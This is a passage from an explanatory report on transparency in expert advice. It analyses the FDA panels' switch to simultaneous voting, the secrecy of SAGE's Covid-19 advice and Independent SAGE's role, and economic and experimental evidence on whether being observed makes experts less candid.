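| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Withdrawn or discontinued | 6 of 70 (8.6%) | 5 of 145 (3.4%) | 0.25 (not significant) |
| New boxed warning | 14 of 43 (32.6%) | 6 of 68 (8.8%) | 0.06 (significant) |
| Stronger boxed warning | 6 of 27 (22.2%) | 14 of 77 (18.2%) | 4.70 (not significant) |

All three percentages fell. The panels recommended 67% of new drugs before the reform and 72% after, a difference that chance could explain, so the declines did not come from the panels becoming stricter. This supports Chan and Markou's interpretation.

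The percentages are not a fair comparison because older drugs have had more time for problems to emerge. A drug that a panel reviewed in 1999 had up to 17 more years to receive a warning than one reviewed in 2016. The hazard ratios in the last column correct for this by comparing how quickly each problem occurred while the drugs were under observation. A ratio below 1 favors simultaneous voting. After the correction, only the result for new boxed warnings is statistically significant. The ratio for stronger warnings is above 1, but it is too imprecise to support much of a conclusion.

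The withdrawal figures are among the least reliable, though they are the easiest to remember. If three of the six early withdrawals had not happened, the rates would have been 4.3% and 3.4%. *Why Simultaneous Voting Makes for Good Decisions*, an article from Chan's own university, Goizueta Business School, leads with these figures and quotes him as saying that "decisions made by simultaneous voting are more than twice as effective". The article also opens with the approval of aducanumab as the sort of mistake that a better process might prevent. No voting method could have prevented that approval, because the FDA acted against its panel's advice.

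The result for new boxed warnings deserves more attention, but the estimated effect may be too large to be credible. A hazard ratio of 0.06 means that the rate of new warnings fell by about 94%, which is a large effect to attribute to the order in which people vote. Only 20 drugs received such warnings, and a model with so few cases and many control variables can easily produce extreme estimates.

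Chan and Markou's counts also suggest another explanation. Before the reform, 27 of the 70 drugs (39%) had a boxed warning when the FDA approved them, compared with 77 of 145 (53%) afterwards. With the drugs that got one later, the totals are 41 of 70 (59%) and 83 of 145 (57%). So about the same share of drugs ended up with a boxed warning in both periods, at least so far, and the main change is that the warning came at approval more often. Catching a danger before a drug goes on sale is a real improvement, and better panel discussions could have helped. But the FDA decides what goes on the label, and after the Vioxx scandal its staff had their own reasons to add warnings early.

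The study has no control group to separate these possibilities. The FDA applied the new procedure to its panels at the same time, so anything else that changed around 2007 could be responsible. Chan and Markou name tighter conflict-of-interest rules as one possible cause. They adjusted for members' declared conflicts, but this would not account for a general increase in caution at the agency.

The FDA's power over labels is another possible explanation. In September 2007, less than two months after the voting reform, Congress passed the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act, which allowed the agency to order safety changes to the labels of drugs already on the market instead of having to negotiate them with the manufacturer. This could bias the comparison in either direction. It made late warnings easier to impose on newly approved drugs, which should have made the reformed panels look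 worse. But it also applied to older drugs. If the FDA used the power in 2009 to add a warning to a drug from 2003, that warning counts as a mistake by a panel that voted in turn. The law also let the agency require safety studies and risk-management plans, which may have helped prevent problems with newer drugs.

A later warning does not always mean that the panel was wrong. Some side effects are so rare that they appear only after hundreds of thousands of people have taken a drug, so a panel can judge the trial data perfectly and still miss them. The reform may well have improved the panels' recommendations, and there is no good evidence that it made them worse. But the drug outcomes cannot show how much of the improvement came from voting.

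### Why did later speakers dissent more?

Broniatowski's *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* found that, in the 1997 to 2005 meetings of the FDA's panel for heart and circulatory devices, members whose seats meant that they spoke later were more likely to vote with the minority. If herding were the main influence on how members vote, late voters should rarely dissent, as in the worked example, where everyone who votes after one side has taken a two-vote lead joins that side.

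Members who spoke later in the discussion were more likely to dissent when the panel voted in turn (p = 0.0058) and, less clearly, when it voted simultaneously (p = 0.045). The order of voting had a weaker effect in the same direction. Hearing other people's votes cannot be the whole explanation, since the pattern also appears in simultaneous votes. Late speakers may have noticed what the others left out, or may feel that repeating the same opinion adds nothing. The chair might also seat certain kinds of members at the end of the table, although Newham and Midjord found no link between seating order and education or regular membership on the drug panels.

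The finding is weaker evidence against herding than it looks, because Broniatowski included only votes in which somebody dissented. That leaves out unanimous votes, where herding would be most complete. The finding also comes from a single panel. In Newham and Midjord's much larger sample, members who sat further along were more likely to repeat the previous vote when the panel voted in turn, as herding would predict, but the effect was tiny and only marginally significant. Both patterns could be real, with some late voters joining a growing majority and others opposing it.

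In Broniatowski's data, the device panel apparently held some simultaneous votes before 2005, whereas Chan and Markou treat August 2007 as the date when every panel switched. If some of their "before" meetings already used the new method, their comparison probably understates its effect on unanimity. If enough panels switched early, they could also have served as the control group that the study lacks.

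Simultaneous voting at the FDA does not change the order in which panel members speak, so the first speakers can still shape the discussion. Chairs could vary who speaks first from one question to the next. This would not necessarily improve the advice, but it would keep the same members from shaping every discussion.

### Public votes without a running tally

With simultaneous voting, the public learns each member's vote only a few minutes later, once colleagues can no longer react to it when casting their own. This removes one source of conformity while depriving the public of almost nothing.

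The reform therefore weakens one argument for secret ballots. It does not show whether secret ballots would produce better advice, because the researchers compared two kinds of public vote, and both expose members to pressure from companies and the audience.

The results don't necessarily apply to panels that meet in private. Chan and Markou think the voting method may matter less there, because members risk less by speaking up when nobody outside is listening. But they point out that status and professional relationships still affect people in private. A chair who asks each member for a conclusion in turn, starting with the most senior, is in effect holding a sequential vote.

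## Why did SAGE work in secret in early 2020, and what did Independent SAGE change?

SAGE's participants discuss the evidence until the chairs can state a common view, which goes to ministers as a set of minutes. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the government kept the minutes and the participants' names secret, but by the end of May 2020 it had published most of both. In the same weeks a group of outside scientists began holding public meetings under the name Independent SAGE. Showing that the group caused the government to publish the material is harder than its founder has suggested.

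### How a question became a minute

SAGE has no permanent members. The government's chief scientific adviser convenes and chairs it. Patrick Vallance held that post in 2020, and Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, co-chaired SAGE during the pandemic. SAGE met 105 times up to February 2022, and more than 350 scientists took part or contributed, according to *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's report on political decision-making (Hallett, 2025).

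A piece of advice usually went through five steps:

1. Officials sent a question. At first most questions came from the secretariat of COBR, the government's crisis committee. From May 2020 a taskforce in the Cabinet Office sent them.
2. A specialist group worked on the answer. The modeling group, for instance, compared results from several universities and argued over the differences before passing anything on.
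3. SAGE discussed the group's papers. Participants, who were outside scientists and expert government advisers, debated the evidence. Observers from government departments could ask a question or clarify a point, and then report back.
4. Civil servants in the Government Office for Science wrote minutes that set out the common view. Vallance and Whitty approved them, and the minutes went round the government.
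5. Vallance and Whitty also briefed the prime minister and other ministers in person.

The fourth step originated with Deirdre Hine, who reviewed the UK's response to swine flu in 2010 and recommended that ministers receive "a unified, rounded statement of scientific advice". Graham Medley, who co-chaired the modeling group, estimated that reaching a common view delayed the advice by two days at most.

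SAGE's experts often knew little more than the public about what the government did with their work. Vallance and Whitty avoided telling them what ministers had said in private, which helped to keep politics out of the discussion. But James Rubin, who co-chaired the behavioral science group, said that its advice often seemed to "disappear into a black hole". The other co-chair, Lucy Yardley, could mostly only guess which decisions it had affected.

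### Why "following the science" made the secrecy matter

From March 2020 ministers gave televised briefings, often standing between two senior SAGE scientists, and said they were "following the science". Calls to publish the evidence grew as soon as they used this phrase, according to a July 2020 blog post from CRASSH, a research center at the University of Cambridge.

A minister who says she weighed the science against jobs and schooling takes responsibility for a judgment that people can dispute without reading any epidemiology. But if she says the science settled the matter, nobody can check her claim without seeing the science.

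The phrase was also misleading because SAGE left policy to ministers, and what at least some of the scientists studied depended partly on what they thought ministers would accept. John Edmunds, a modeler at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, told the Inquiry that the modeling group was slow to examine lockdowns in detail in early March 2020. He had not been sure that such radical measures were politically acceptable. An outsider who could read the group's papers might have noticed how little attention lockdowns were getting.

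The phrase also harmed the experts. Parts of the media came to believe that scientists were directing policy, and some scientists faced personal attacks as a result. Publishing the advice would at least have let people distinguish it from the ministers' own decisions.

### Vallance's reasons

Members of Parliament asked for the names of SAGE's experts before most of the press did. On 25 March 2020 Vallance told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that he was "very much in favour" of making SAGE's evidence as open as possible. Five days later the committee's chair asked him for the names and affiliations of all the experts who had attended, the dates of the meetings and the membership of the sub-groups (Clark, 2020, *Composition of SAGE and sub-groups informing the Government response to COVID-19*).

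Vallance (2020), in *Composition of the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) and subgroups*, replied on 4 April. He gave the dates of 21 meetings, the sizes of four expert groups that fed into SAGE (the largest, on modeling, had 40 to 45 participants) and a list of specialties, but no names. He offered three reasons for withholding them:

- The Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure, a government body that advises on security, had recommended it, partly for the participants' personal safety.
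- It was standard procedure for meetings of COBR, which SAGE advises.
- It protected participants from lobbying and "other forms of unwanted influence" that might make their advice less impartial.

Participants were free to reveal that they had attended SAGE meetings. The government would publish the minutes, the supporting documents and the names of participants who agreed to be named only after SAGE stopped meeting on the emergency.

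The security argument had some merit. Hallett condemns the abuse and threats that scientists later received, and some members of Independent SAGE, whose names were public from the start, suffered sustained online abuse. This is a reason to withhold names, but it does little to justify withholding the minutes, since civil servants could have removed any names from them.

The precedent better explains why the minutes were delayed. SAGE's earlier emergencies had mostly been short, and the government published the minutes when each was over. It did this after the Zika outbreak of 2016 and the near collapse of a reservoir dam in 2019, according to the Government Office for Science's *Government publishes SAGE minutes*. Waiting does little harm when an emergency lasts a few weeks. But SAGE kept meeting about Covid-19 until February 2022, so under the rule in Vallance's letter the public would have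 waited two years to read the minutes of the first meeting.

The lobbying argument is harder to assess. *Conflicts of interest among the UK government's covid-19 advisers* (Thacker, 2020) quotes Rob Weissman, president of the American campaign group Public Citizen, who argued that well-connected companies always find out who the advisers are, so secrecy hides their names only from the public. Weissman had no specific evidence about SAGE, but some participants chose to disclose their role, and a lobbyist could have started with them.

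Vallance did not mention candor, the most familiar argument for closed meetings. The Government Office for Science gave that reason later, explaining on SAGE's web page that the old practice had allowed ministers to consider "free and frank advice".

### Eight weeks from refusal to publication

Clark wrote again on 20 April. Vallance and Whitty (2020) replied on 23 April that transparency helped maintain public trust and allowed other scientists to challenge the evidence. They promised to release batches of evidence papers about once a month, as the authors gave permission. They did not mention names or minutes.

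The next day the *Guardian* reported that two of the prime minister's political advisers, Dominic Cummings and Ben Warner, had attended SAGE meetings. Downing Street denied that they had influenced the advice. According to Hallett, Cummings attended four meetings in March and April as an observer, while Warner had attended many, starting on 20 February. Warner had been attending for six weeks when Vallance wrote his letter, which named several of the public bodies represented at SAGE but did not mention the prime minister's office.

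Vallance had defended secrecy as a protection against unwanted influence, but it also kept the public from knowing that the prime minister's staff were attending SAGE meetings. There is a reasonable case for letting such staff listen, since Hallett thinks observers can usefully relay a debate to ministers who were not there.

On 3 May David King, a former chief scientific adviser, announced in the *Sunday Times* that he was forming Independent SAGE. The next day the group held its first meeting, live on YouTube, and the government published the list of SAGE's participants. Research Professional News reported that two experts had refused to be named and that the list left out government officials, so the list alone would probably not have exposed Cummings or Warner. By July it had 55 names, which suggests that most of the experts did not need anonymity, at least by then. The list also let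 critics examine SAGE's makeup. Several specialists told Thacker that SAGE had too many modelers, or too few experts in public health.

On 29 May, the Government Office for Science released the minutes of SAGE's first 34 meetings. By then it had also put more than 100 evidence papers online. It held back the minutes of meetings after 7 May because ministers were still considering the advice in them. It said it would publish future minutes and papers within a month of each meeting, with some redactions. Vallance wrote in the *Telegraph* that he wanted to publish as close to real time as possible while giving ministers the time they needed.

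Some SAGE papers came out in less than a month. On 12 June the government published an eight-day-old paper on how far apart people should stand. It recommended extra precautions, such as face coverings, wherever people could not keep two meters apart. When ministers announced on 23 June that they would relax the two-meter rule, the paper had been public for 11 days, so anyone could compare the decision with the science.

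At a House of Lords hearing in July, Vallance said that "we definitely made a mistake early on" by not publishing the minutes and papers quickly, and Whitty agreed. Vallance also said, according to Research Professional News, that speculation about the papers and about who was on SAGE had been "far more exciting and fruity than the truth". If he was right, the secrecy had protected little and made the group look worse than it was.

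The participants' financial interests stayed secret for longer than their names. SAGE required participants to declare conflicts of interest, but in December 2020 the Government Office for Science was still refusing to give Thacker the signed forms. It said it was looking for a lawful way to publish them. In 2011, the Commons science committee had called for both the names and the interests to be made public.

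### Who can take credit for the change?

King has said he does not think it was a coincidence that the government published the names on the day his group first met. He may be right about the date, but the government must have decided to publish earlier, because officials had to offer dozens of experts the chance to opt out and could hardly have done that overnight. They might have heard about King's plans and chosen the same day.

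SAGE was already under strong pressure to publish the names. *Nature* had criticized its secrecy in a March editorial, Clark's committee had asked for the list on 30 March, and other politicians and researchers had joined in. The news about Cummings then turned a complaint about procedure into a political scandal. Clark welcomed the list as something his committee had called for, and he deserves more credit for it than King does. His committee also deserves most of the credit for the evidence papers, because Vallance and Whitty replied directly to his letter with a promise to publish them, before Independent SAGE existed.

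The early publication of SAGE's minutes is the change that Independent SAGE can most plausibly claim to have influenced. On 23 April the government had still not offered to publish them early, and when it published them on 29 May, the new group had been meeting in public for nearly four weeks. Newspapers were quoting its reports, and viewers could watch scientists discuss the evidence while the official minutes stayed secret. But others were pressing for the documents in the same weeks, including the Open Society Justice Initiative, which made a formal request on 22 May. Vallance had also told MPs in March that he favored openness. The CRASSH post concludes that the group probably added to the pressure and that nobody can isolate a single cause. That seems right, since there is no good evidence that the government would have kept the minutes secret if King had done nothing.

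### How Independent SAGE worked

King had been the government's chief scientific adviser during the 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic among British livestock. He set up Independent SAGE with The Citizens, a nonprofit journalism organization, and about a dozen experts in fields such as public health and health policy. A few of its members also served on the official SAGE or its sub-groups.

Independent SAGE's members met online in private for 90 minutes every Thursday evening. A separate group of behavioral scientists met on Tuesdays and reported to them. From 26 June 2020, the members also held a public briefing every Friday. Ministers had just ended their daily press conferences, and the members thought the public had lost its regular source of information. Each briefing opened with the latest figures on infections and deaths, often followed by a new report or a guest speaker. In the second half,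 the members took questions from journalists, the public, politicians and trade unions, which The Citizens had collected and selected. As many as 20,000 people watched.

Independent SAGE also chose its own subjects. Martin McKee, a public health professor who has been a member, complained to Thacker that the official SAGE "cannot set its own agenda" and could answer only the government's questions. According to Hallett, however, the official sub-groups could start their own work, and the modelers often did. But many of the government's questions were poor. Rubin found some of the early ones vague, and Vallance thought that officials often asked for more detail than the evidence could support.

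The government wanted to start reopening schools in England on 1 June 2020. On 22 May, Independent SAGE published a draft report on reopening for consultation, working with the *British Medical Journal* and Mumsnet, an online forum for parents. In the final version, the group argued that waiting two more weeks might halve children's risk of infection and would allow time to set up a working contact-tracing system. Independent SAGE had chosen the question, asked parents about it and told the government what to do, whereas the official SAGE was not supposed to recommend policy. Independent SAGE's members say that many schools used the report to delay reopening, though they admit that their influence on the national government was "at best indirect".

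Independent SAGE's members openly took sides. They had agreed that policy should suppress the virus as far as possible with the fewest possible restrictions, and protect the people who were already worst off. They were willing to give advice when they thought the evidence was sufficient, even if not conclusive.

The public saw Independent SAGE's members present conclusions and answer questions, but could not watch the Thursday discussions or the drafting of the reports. This was closer to a long press conference than to a SAGE meeting that anyone could sit in on, so the comparison made by Karl Friston, a neuroscientist who advised the group, is misleading. Independent SAGE's experience therefore does not show whether an official panel could deliberate in public during an emergency. It does show that scientists could take the public's questions every week without a minister beside them. The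 CRASSH post suggests that some of SAGE's own experts could have spared an hour for this, which would not have required them to open their deliberations.

### The case against it

Independent SAGE's name caused confusion almost at once. On the day of the group's draft schools report, Angela Rayner, the deputy leader of the opposition Labour Party, tweeted that "SAGE" had concluded that 1 June was too soon to reopen schools. She tried to correct herself and later deleted the tweets. Broadcasters also introduced members of the group as government advisers, and the members had to correct them on air.

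Critics also objected that the group mixed advice with campaigning. The statistician David Spiegelhalter thought scientists should not say what the policy ought to be, because it depends on so much besides science. The *Daily Mail* accused King of building a left-wing cabal. Others said members were speaking outside their expertise. A group of volunteers who broadly agree about the aims of policy may also fail to notice their own mistakes.

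King replied that the group wanted to supplement SAGE's advice, not rival it. He called political ideology irrelevant, and said that experts should give scientific advice and leave decisions to ministers. This does not fit well with the members' description of themselves as "issue advocates". They take the term from the political scientist Roger Pielke, who distinguishes issue advocates, who argue for a particular course of action, from "honest brokers", who set out a range of options and leave the choice to others.

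Independent SAGE's better defense is that nobody can separate science from policy as cleanly as Spiegelhalter would like. Experts bring values to their work when they choose what to study and how much evidence to demand, and those who claim to be neutral may only be hiding those values. Edmunds's evidence about lockdown modeling supports this defense, since a guess about politics had shaped what the official modelers examined. Melanie Smallman, who studies science and society at University College London, used the same premise against the group, calling the name "Independent SAGE" an oxymoron because no adviser can be independent of politics.

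The members also point out that they never fundamentally disagreed with SAGE's own advice. Their disagreements were with the government, though they sometimes supported it. In early 2021, for example, they backed its controversial decision to lengthen the gap between vaccine doses so that more people could get a first dose sooner. They concede that the group's name may have confused people and that like-minded experts risk groupthink, which they tried to limit by inviting outside speakers.

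Open advocacy by scientists seems acceptable as long as the audience can recognize it as advocacy. Independent SAGE made that harder than it needed to be by borrowing SAGE's name and using the slogan "Following the Science". It probably meant the slogan to mock ministers, but it was making the same claim it criticized them for.

### What the consensus minutes left out

SAGE's published minutes gave the group's common view without the debate behind it. Hallett found that they excluded minority or dissenting opinions, some of which could have been significant, so readers could easily assume that every expert present had agreed.

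Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist in the modeling group, told the Inquiry that SAGE put too much emphasis on consensus. He thought a single view gave ministers too few options and pushed their decisions in one direction. Leon Danon, another modeler, added that researchers from two London institutions had dominated the group, which he believed made its advice less robust. If both are right, the consensus depended partly on which researchers took part, and the minutes did not show this.

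Whitty called the omission of dissent a "potential weakness" but did not think it left ministers uninformed. He and Vallance tried to describe the range of opinion when they briefed the prime minister, and officials who had observed a meeting could object if the minutes were wrong. Hallett was only partly convinced. The briefings helped only the people who attended them or read a summary, and it is unclear whether the officials felt able to contradict the scientists. From May 2020 the public could read the minutes, but it had no way to check them against the meetings or to hear Vallance and Whitty explain to the prime minister where the experts had disagreed.

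Defenders of the system say that ministers need a usable answer. Jonathan Van-Tam, then a deputy chief medical officer, argued that a prime minister given conflicting opinions would ask which expert to believe, and would then act on one person's view instead of one that many specialists had tested. Angela McLean, who co-chaired the modeling group from March 2020 and later succeeded Vallance, distinguished a consensus from a compromise. Whitty likewise said that SAGE should describe a central view and the spread of opinion around it, and report a consensus only where scientists agreed.

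The minutes often fell short of Whitty's description. Some included ratings of SAGE's confidence in its findings, but most did not, and he told the Inquiry that SAGE should have included them from the beginning.

Hallett concluded that the consensus approach had worked on balance, and that recording every variant of opinion would have caused much longer delays. Her point about delays is fair, but few people had asked SAGE to record every variant. It could have recorded the one or two most important disagreements in a few sentences. Advisers in Scotland and Wales, working in the same emergency, told their governments when they had failed to agree. But that did not necessarily help the public. Linda Bauld, a public health professor in Edinburgh, told Thacker that the Scottish group's published minutes contained too little information to be useful.

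Van-Tam's argument also assumes that ministers will hear only the agreed view. In September 2020 Boris Johnson, the prime minister, met scientists who opposed the prevailing advice, including Carl Heneghan of Oxford University. A prime minister may be right to seek out critics, but if the official minutes leave out dissent, he is more likely to hear it from people he has picked himself, without the other experts there to answer them.

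Hallett recommends that in future emergencies the minutes state how confident the group is, identify the main uncertainties and explain their causes. She also wants advisers to offer a range of options and leave the choice to ministers. These changes would help the public as much as the government if the public sees the minutes. They might also give the chairs a new reason to be cautious, since opponents of a policy could quote any disagreement in the minutes.

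In Northern Ireland, the Department of Health's chief scientific adviser set up a local expert group in April 2020, but even the Executive, the region's power-sharing government, did not receive records of its meetings. Arlene Foster, who led the Executive, told the Inquiry that elected decision-makers should be able to see minutes and understand why some experts dissented. Hallett found no evidence that Northern Ireland's politicians had asked for the papers.

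### The Inquiry's recommendation and the government's reply

Official reviews have mostly sided with the critics of secrecy but have not recommended that SAGE meet in public. In a joint report in October 2021, the Commons health and science committees called for "strong external and structured challenge to scientific advice", including from other countries and a wider range of disciplines. They considered it a serious error that the UK had not properly examined the approaches of Taiwan, Singapore and South Korea. This recommendation depends on publication, because outsiders can't challenge advice they haven't seen.

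In November 2025, the Inquiry recommended that the UK government and the devolved administrations routinely publish technical advice "at the earliest opportunity", along with the minutes of expert advisory groups. This recommendation (Recommendation 4) covers emergencies that affect the whole country's systems, such as a pandemic. It lets governments withhold material for good reasons, such as commercial confidentiality, personal safety, national security or legal privilege.

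These examples omit candor, as does the American list of grounds for closing a meeting, and they also omit lobbying. The exception for personal safety could have justified withholding the names in April 2020, but hardly the minutes. To protect advisers, the Inquiry also recommends giving them guidance on personal and online security and someone to turn to when they receive threats.

Recommendation 4 also applies to economic and social advice, which matters because SAGE's minutes show only one of the things that ministers considered. Bauld pointed out in 2020 that the government never published the economic and political considerations it weighed against SAGE's advice. In September 2020, for example, SAGE advised a short "circuit breaker" lockdown, and ministers did not impose a second lockdown in England until November. Because SAGE now aimed to publish within a month, the public could learn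 of the disagreement while it still mattered, but it was much harder to judge whether ministers had good reasons to disagree.

The UK Government (2026) replied in March 2026 that it broadly agreed with the Inquiry's recommendations. Much of its answer to Recommendation 4 covers other subjects, such as a website on how households can prepare for emergencies. On SAGE, it pointed to guidance from 2024, which predates the recommendation and includes a commitment to publish papers and minutes "as and when appropriate". It said officials would try to publish as soon as practicable and might redact sensitive passages. It did not specifically promise to publish economic advice.

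The government also reserved the right to withhold more than the Inquiry's examples suggest. It said that full disclosure might be wrong in a new kind of emergency where publishing the advice could do harm. The government of the day would decide, considering the nature of the emergency, how mature the advice was and public opinion. The nature of the emergency is a reasonable ground, since a future emergency might involve an attacker who reads the minutes. The maturity of the advice is a more doubtful one, because advice in a fast-moving crisis is nearly always provisional, and outside experts can help most while it still is. Public opinion is the most worrying ground, because a minister could use it to withhold advice that was embarrassing, even if the government only meant to consider how people might react.

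Under the reply, ministers also decide when to publish, whereas the British *Principles* of 2010 leave the timing to the panel. SAGE's experience in 2020 makes another long delay less likely, and any government that tried it would face pressure from the start. But the reply's wording would still allow a future government to repeat the refusal of April 2020 and say that publication was not yet appropriate.

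## Does being watched make experts less candid?

Economists have studied the claim that privacy makes experts more candid by assuming that panel members care about their careers and want observers to think they are competent. Such an expert can have a reason to withhold a useful warning even if nobody threatens or bribes her. A laboratory experiment and a surprise rule change at the US Federal Reserve both suggest that publishing what experts say changes what they are willing to say, but it is much less clear that their advice gets worse overall.

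### A warning that costs its author

Suppose a panel is reviewing a product that has a 20% chance of being dangerous. Half of the experts on such panels are able and read the evidence correctly 90% of the time. The other half are weaker and read it correctly 60% of the time. Each expert knows which kind she is, but observers do not.

One of the weaker experts sees a sign of danger. She can report it or keep quiet, and observers will take silence to mean that she saw nothing wrong. Later everyone learns whether the product was dangerous. If observers assume that all experts report honestly, her position is as follows:

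1. Out of 1,000 such products, 200 are dangerous and 800 are safe. A weaker expert sees a sign of danger in 120 of the dangerous ones (60%) and, by mistake, in 320 of the safe ones (40%). When she sees a sign, the chance of danger is therefore 120 out of 440, or 27%.
2. Observers will judge her by whether she turns out to be right. Able experts are right 90 times in 100 and weaker ones 60 times, so an expert who was right is able with probability 90/150, or 0.6. An expert who was wrong is able with probability 10/50, or 0.2.
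3. If she speaks, she has a 27% chance of being right and a 73% chance of being wrong. On average, observers will put the probability that she is able at 0.27 × 0.6 + 0.73 × 0.2, or about 0.31.
4. If she keeps quiet, the odds reverse, and the average is 0.73 × 0.6 + 0.27 × 0.2, or about 0.49.

A weaker expert who sees a sign of danger keeps quiet if she cares only about her reputation. Honest reporting is therefore not stable, because once observers expect it, weaker experts gain by staying silent. But an able expert who sees the same sign puts the probability of danger at 69%, and speaking serves her reputation better (0.48) than silence (0.32).

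The panel may need the weaker expert's warning. A rise in the chance of danger from 20% to 27% could justify another test, and weak warnings add up. If four weaker experts independently saw signs of danger, and there was no other evidence, that chance would be 56%.

Observers would eventually stop assuming that experts report honestly. If they realized that weaker experts never gave warnings, they would take any warning as proof of ability, even one that turned out to be false. Weaker experts would then want to give warnings too. With these numbers, they would settle at reporting about 55% of the signs they see, because at that rate speaking and staying silent are equally good for their reputations, and the panel would still lose almost half of their warnings.

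Asking experts for probabilities instead of a yes or no would not necessarily help. In this example, an able expert would say either 69% or 3%, so an expert who honestly said 27% would reveal that she was one of the weaker ones.

The example leaves out a lot, including that most experts presumably care whether people get hurt, and that one who cares enough will speak even if it harms her reputation. But it shows that experts have the strongest incentive to keep quiet when a danger is unlikely and the evidence for it is weak, a situation that risk panels often face.

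### What observers see, and when

The main models differ in what observers can see and in what experts know about themselves. Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, distinguishes information about an adviser's action, such as the advice he gave, from information about its consequences. In his model, publishing the consequences helps, but publishing the action can do harm.

In his simplest example, restated in terms of risk, a product is equally likely to be dangerous or safe. An able adviser always recognizes a real danger but can only guess when the product is safe. A weaker adviser always guesses. If observers see the advice and later learn the truth, they know that an adviser who called a dangerous product safe is weak. They learn nothing about ability from a false alarm, because able advisers raise just as many. Every adviser therefore says "danger", and the advice is right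 half the time. If observers learn only whether the advice was right, advisers do best by following their evidence, and the advice is right five times in eight. Conformity leads to too many warnings here, whereas it led to too few in the earlier example.

In Prat's model, advisers do not know how able they are. This makes the problem in the earlier example worse, because an adviser who sees a sign of danger then has reason to think they are less able. Weaker experts see such signs in 44% of cases, compared with 26% for able ones, mainly because they have more false alarms. With those numbers, Prat's condition for honest advice fails, and observers can't restore it by adjusting their expectations.

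Prat's remedy of publishing the consequences but not the advice would not help when an expert thinks the chance of danger is below half. She is more likely to be right if she says "safe", so judging her only on results still rewards her for not warning. Prat assumes the evidence is strong enough to change which answer is more likely to be correct, but warnings about rare disasters often rest on weaker evidence.

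He also concludes that nobody should reveal advice until its consequences are visible, because in his model fear of being proved wrong keeps advisers honest. For a drug, this could mean waiting years. If the government acts on a warning and prevents the harm, outsiders may never find out whether the warning was right.

A promise of secrecy is also hard to keep. Prat points out that once an adviser has acted, the employer always learns something by looking at what the adviser did, and would learn most in the cases where it should have promised not to look.

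In Levy's model of committee voting (*Decision Making in Committees*, 2007), outsiders judge each member by the group's decision when votes are secret. Members then go along with whatever bias already exists. If a reform needs a supermajority, for instance, they vote against it more often, and a committee with public votes is more likely to accept it. Secrecy can still produce better decisions if the voting rule is right. The effect of publishing votes therefore depends partly on how many votes a proposal needs.

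Visser and Swank (2007), in *On Committees of Experts*, explain why committees show a united front. In their model, able members all form the same view, so visible disagreement suggests that at least one member is not very good. Members who lost the argument have as much reason to hide the disagreement as those who won. Visser and Swank quote Schultz, a former vice-chairman of the Federal Reserve: "We should argue in the Board meetings but close ranks in public." Only 8% of the policy votes cast by members of the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee between 1966 and 1996 were dissents.

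The same concern can distort the decision itself. If a project needs unanimous support, outsiders can infer from an approval that the members agreed, and may suspect from a rejection that they did not. Members who care about their reputations may then approve a project they privately think is unwise. The same motive could partly explain SAGE's consensus minutes, but their defenders said the minutes gave ministers something they could use, and nobody seems to have tested whether reputation played a part.

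These models make different predictions, mostly because they rest on different assumptions about whether experts know their own ability. Experts who don't know how good they are tend to conform, while those who do, like the members in Levy's model, may instead exaggerate to look confident. Both situations probably occur on real panels. A heart specialist on a drug panel knows that she is not the best judge of a statistical method, but she may not know how her judgment of heart drugs compares with another heart specialist's.

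### A laboratory test

Fehrler and Hughes (2018) tested the reputational argument directly in *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*. According to their 2016 draft, 132 students in Zurich played 20 rounds in groups of two "voters" and one "observer" who judged them.

In each round a coin toss picked a blue jar or a red jar, and two voters had to decide which it was. Each voter had a 25% chance of being well informed, which meant she received a ball of the same color as the jar. Otherwise she received a ball drawn at random from a jar in which only 11 of the 20 balls had the right color, so her evidence was little better than a guess. In a quick straw poll, the voters told each other what they had seen. They then chatted by computer for 90 seconds and voted. The group chose red only if both voted for it, which made blue the default.

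The voters' pay depended entirely on how likely the observer thought they were to be well informed, not on getting the color right. The observer earned more for judging this likelihood accurately. Fehrler and Hughes varied what the observer could see. Under secrecy, the observer saw only the group's decision and the true color. In the middle condition, the observer also saw each person's vote, and under full transparency, the observer could also follow the straw poll and the chat.

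| What the observer saw | Wrong when the jar was blue (the default) | Wrong when the jar was red | Wrong overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group decision only | 28.3% | 25.8% | 27.0% |
| Decision and individual votes | 15.5% | 46.1% | 30.8% |
| Decision, votes and discussion | 15.8% | 50.7% | 33.3% |

Compared with secrecy, full transparency roughly doubled the error rate when the right answer was to depart from the default and nearly halved it when the default was right. Both differences are statistically significant. The overall rise in the error rate from 27% to 33% is less certain, because each figure has a standard error of more than three percentage points.

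The chat logs show how this happened. Under secrecy, nine in ten voters told their partner whether they were well informed, and almost none lied. Under full transparency, only half said anything about this, and 51% of those who claimed to be well informed were lying. Poorly informed voters therefore couldn't tell whether to trust a partner's claim. When a partner claimed to be well informed and had seen the other color, a poorly informed voter always switched to the partner's side under secrecy, but did so less than half the time under full transparency. Switching in front of the observer would have revealed that her own evidence was poor.

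Keeping discussion private but making votes public worked less well than secrecy, although Fehrler and Hughes had expected the two to work equally well because the voters could still talk in private. When only their votes were public, 19% of the well-informed voters lied to their partners about what they had seen. They seem to have wanted to be the only one to vote correctly, since a partner who also did so would have looked just as clever. A panel that keeps its discussion private but publishes named votes may therefore fail to protect candor.

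The effect of publicity on a risk panel depends largely on what happens by default. If officials act only if the whole panel agrees there is a danger, the experiment suggests that publicity would lead to more missed dangers and fewer false alarms. If a product stays off the market until the whole panel agrees it is safe, publicity would have the opposite effect. Most FDA panels don't need unanimity, so the effect on them could be smaller or different.

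The experiment's design also put openness at a disadvantage. The voters had no stake in the right answer, could not prepare, and were paired with a stranger they would not have to face afterwards. Economists usually expect observation to make people work harder, but extra effort could not improve the voters' information in this experiment because it came from drawing a ball from a jar.

### The Federal Reserve's hidden transcripts

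The best evidence from a real committee comes from the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets US interest rates. From the mid-1970s its staff taped the meetings to help them write the minutes. Members believed that the staff then erased the tapes, but most didn't know that the staff first typed up and filed a nearly verbatim transcript. They learned this on a conference call on 15 October 1993, while Congressman Henry Gonzalez was pressing the Federal Reserve to be more open. The committee soon agreed to publish the existing transcripts once they were five years old, and later extended the policy to new ones.

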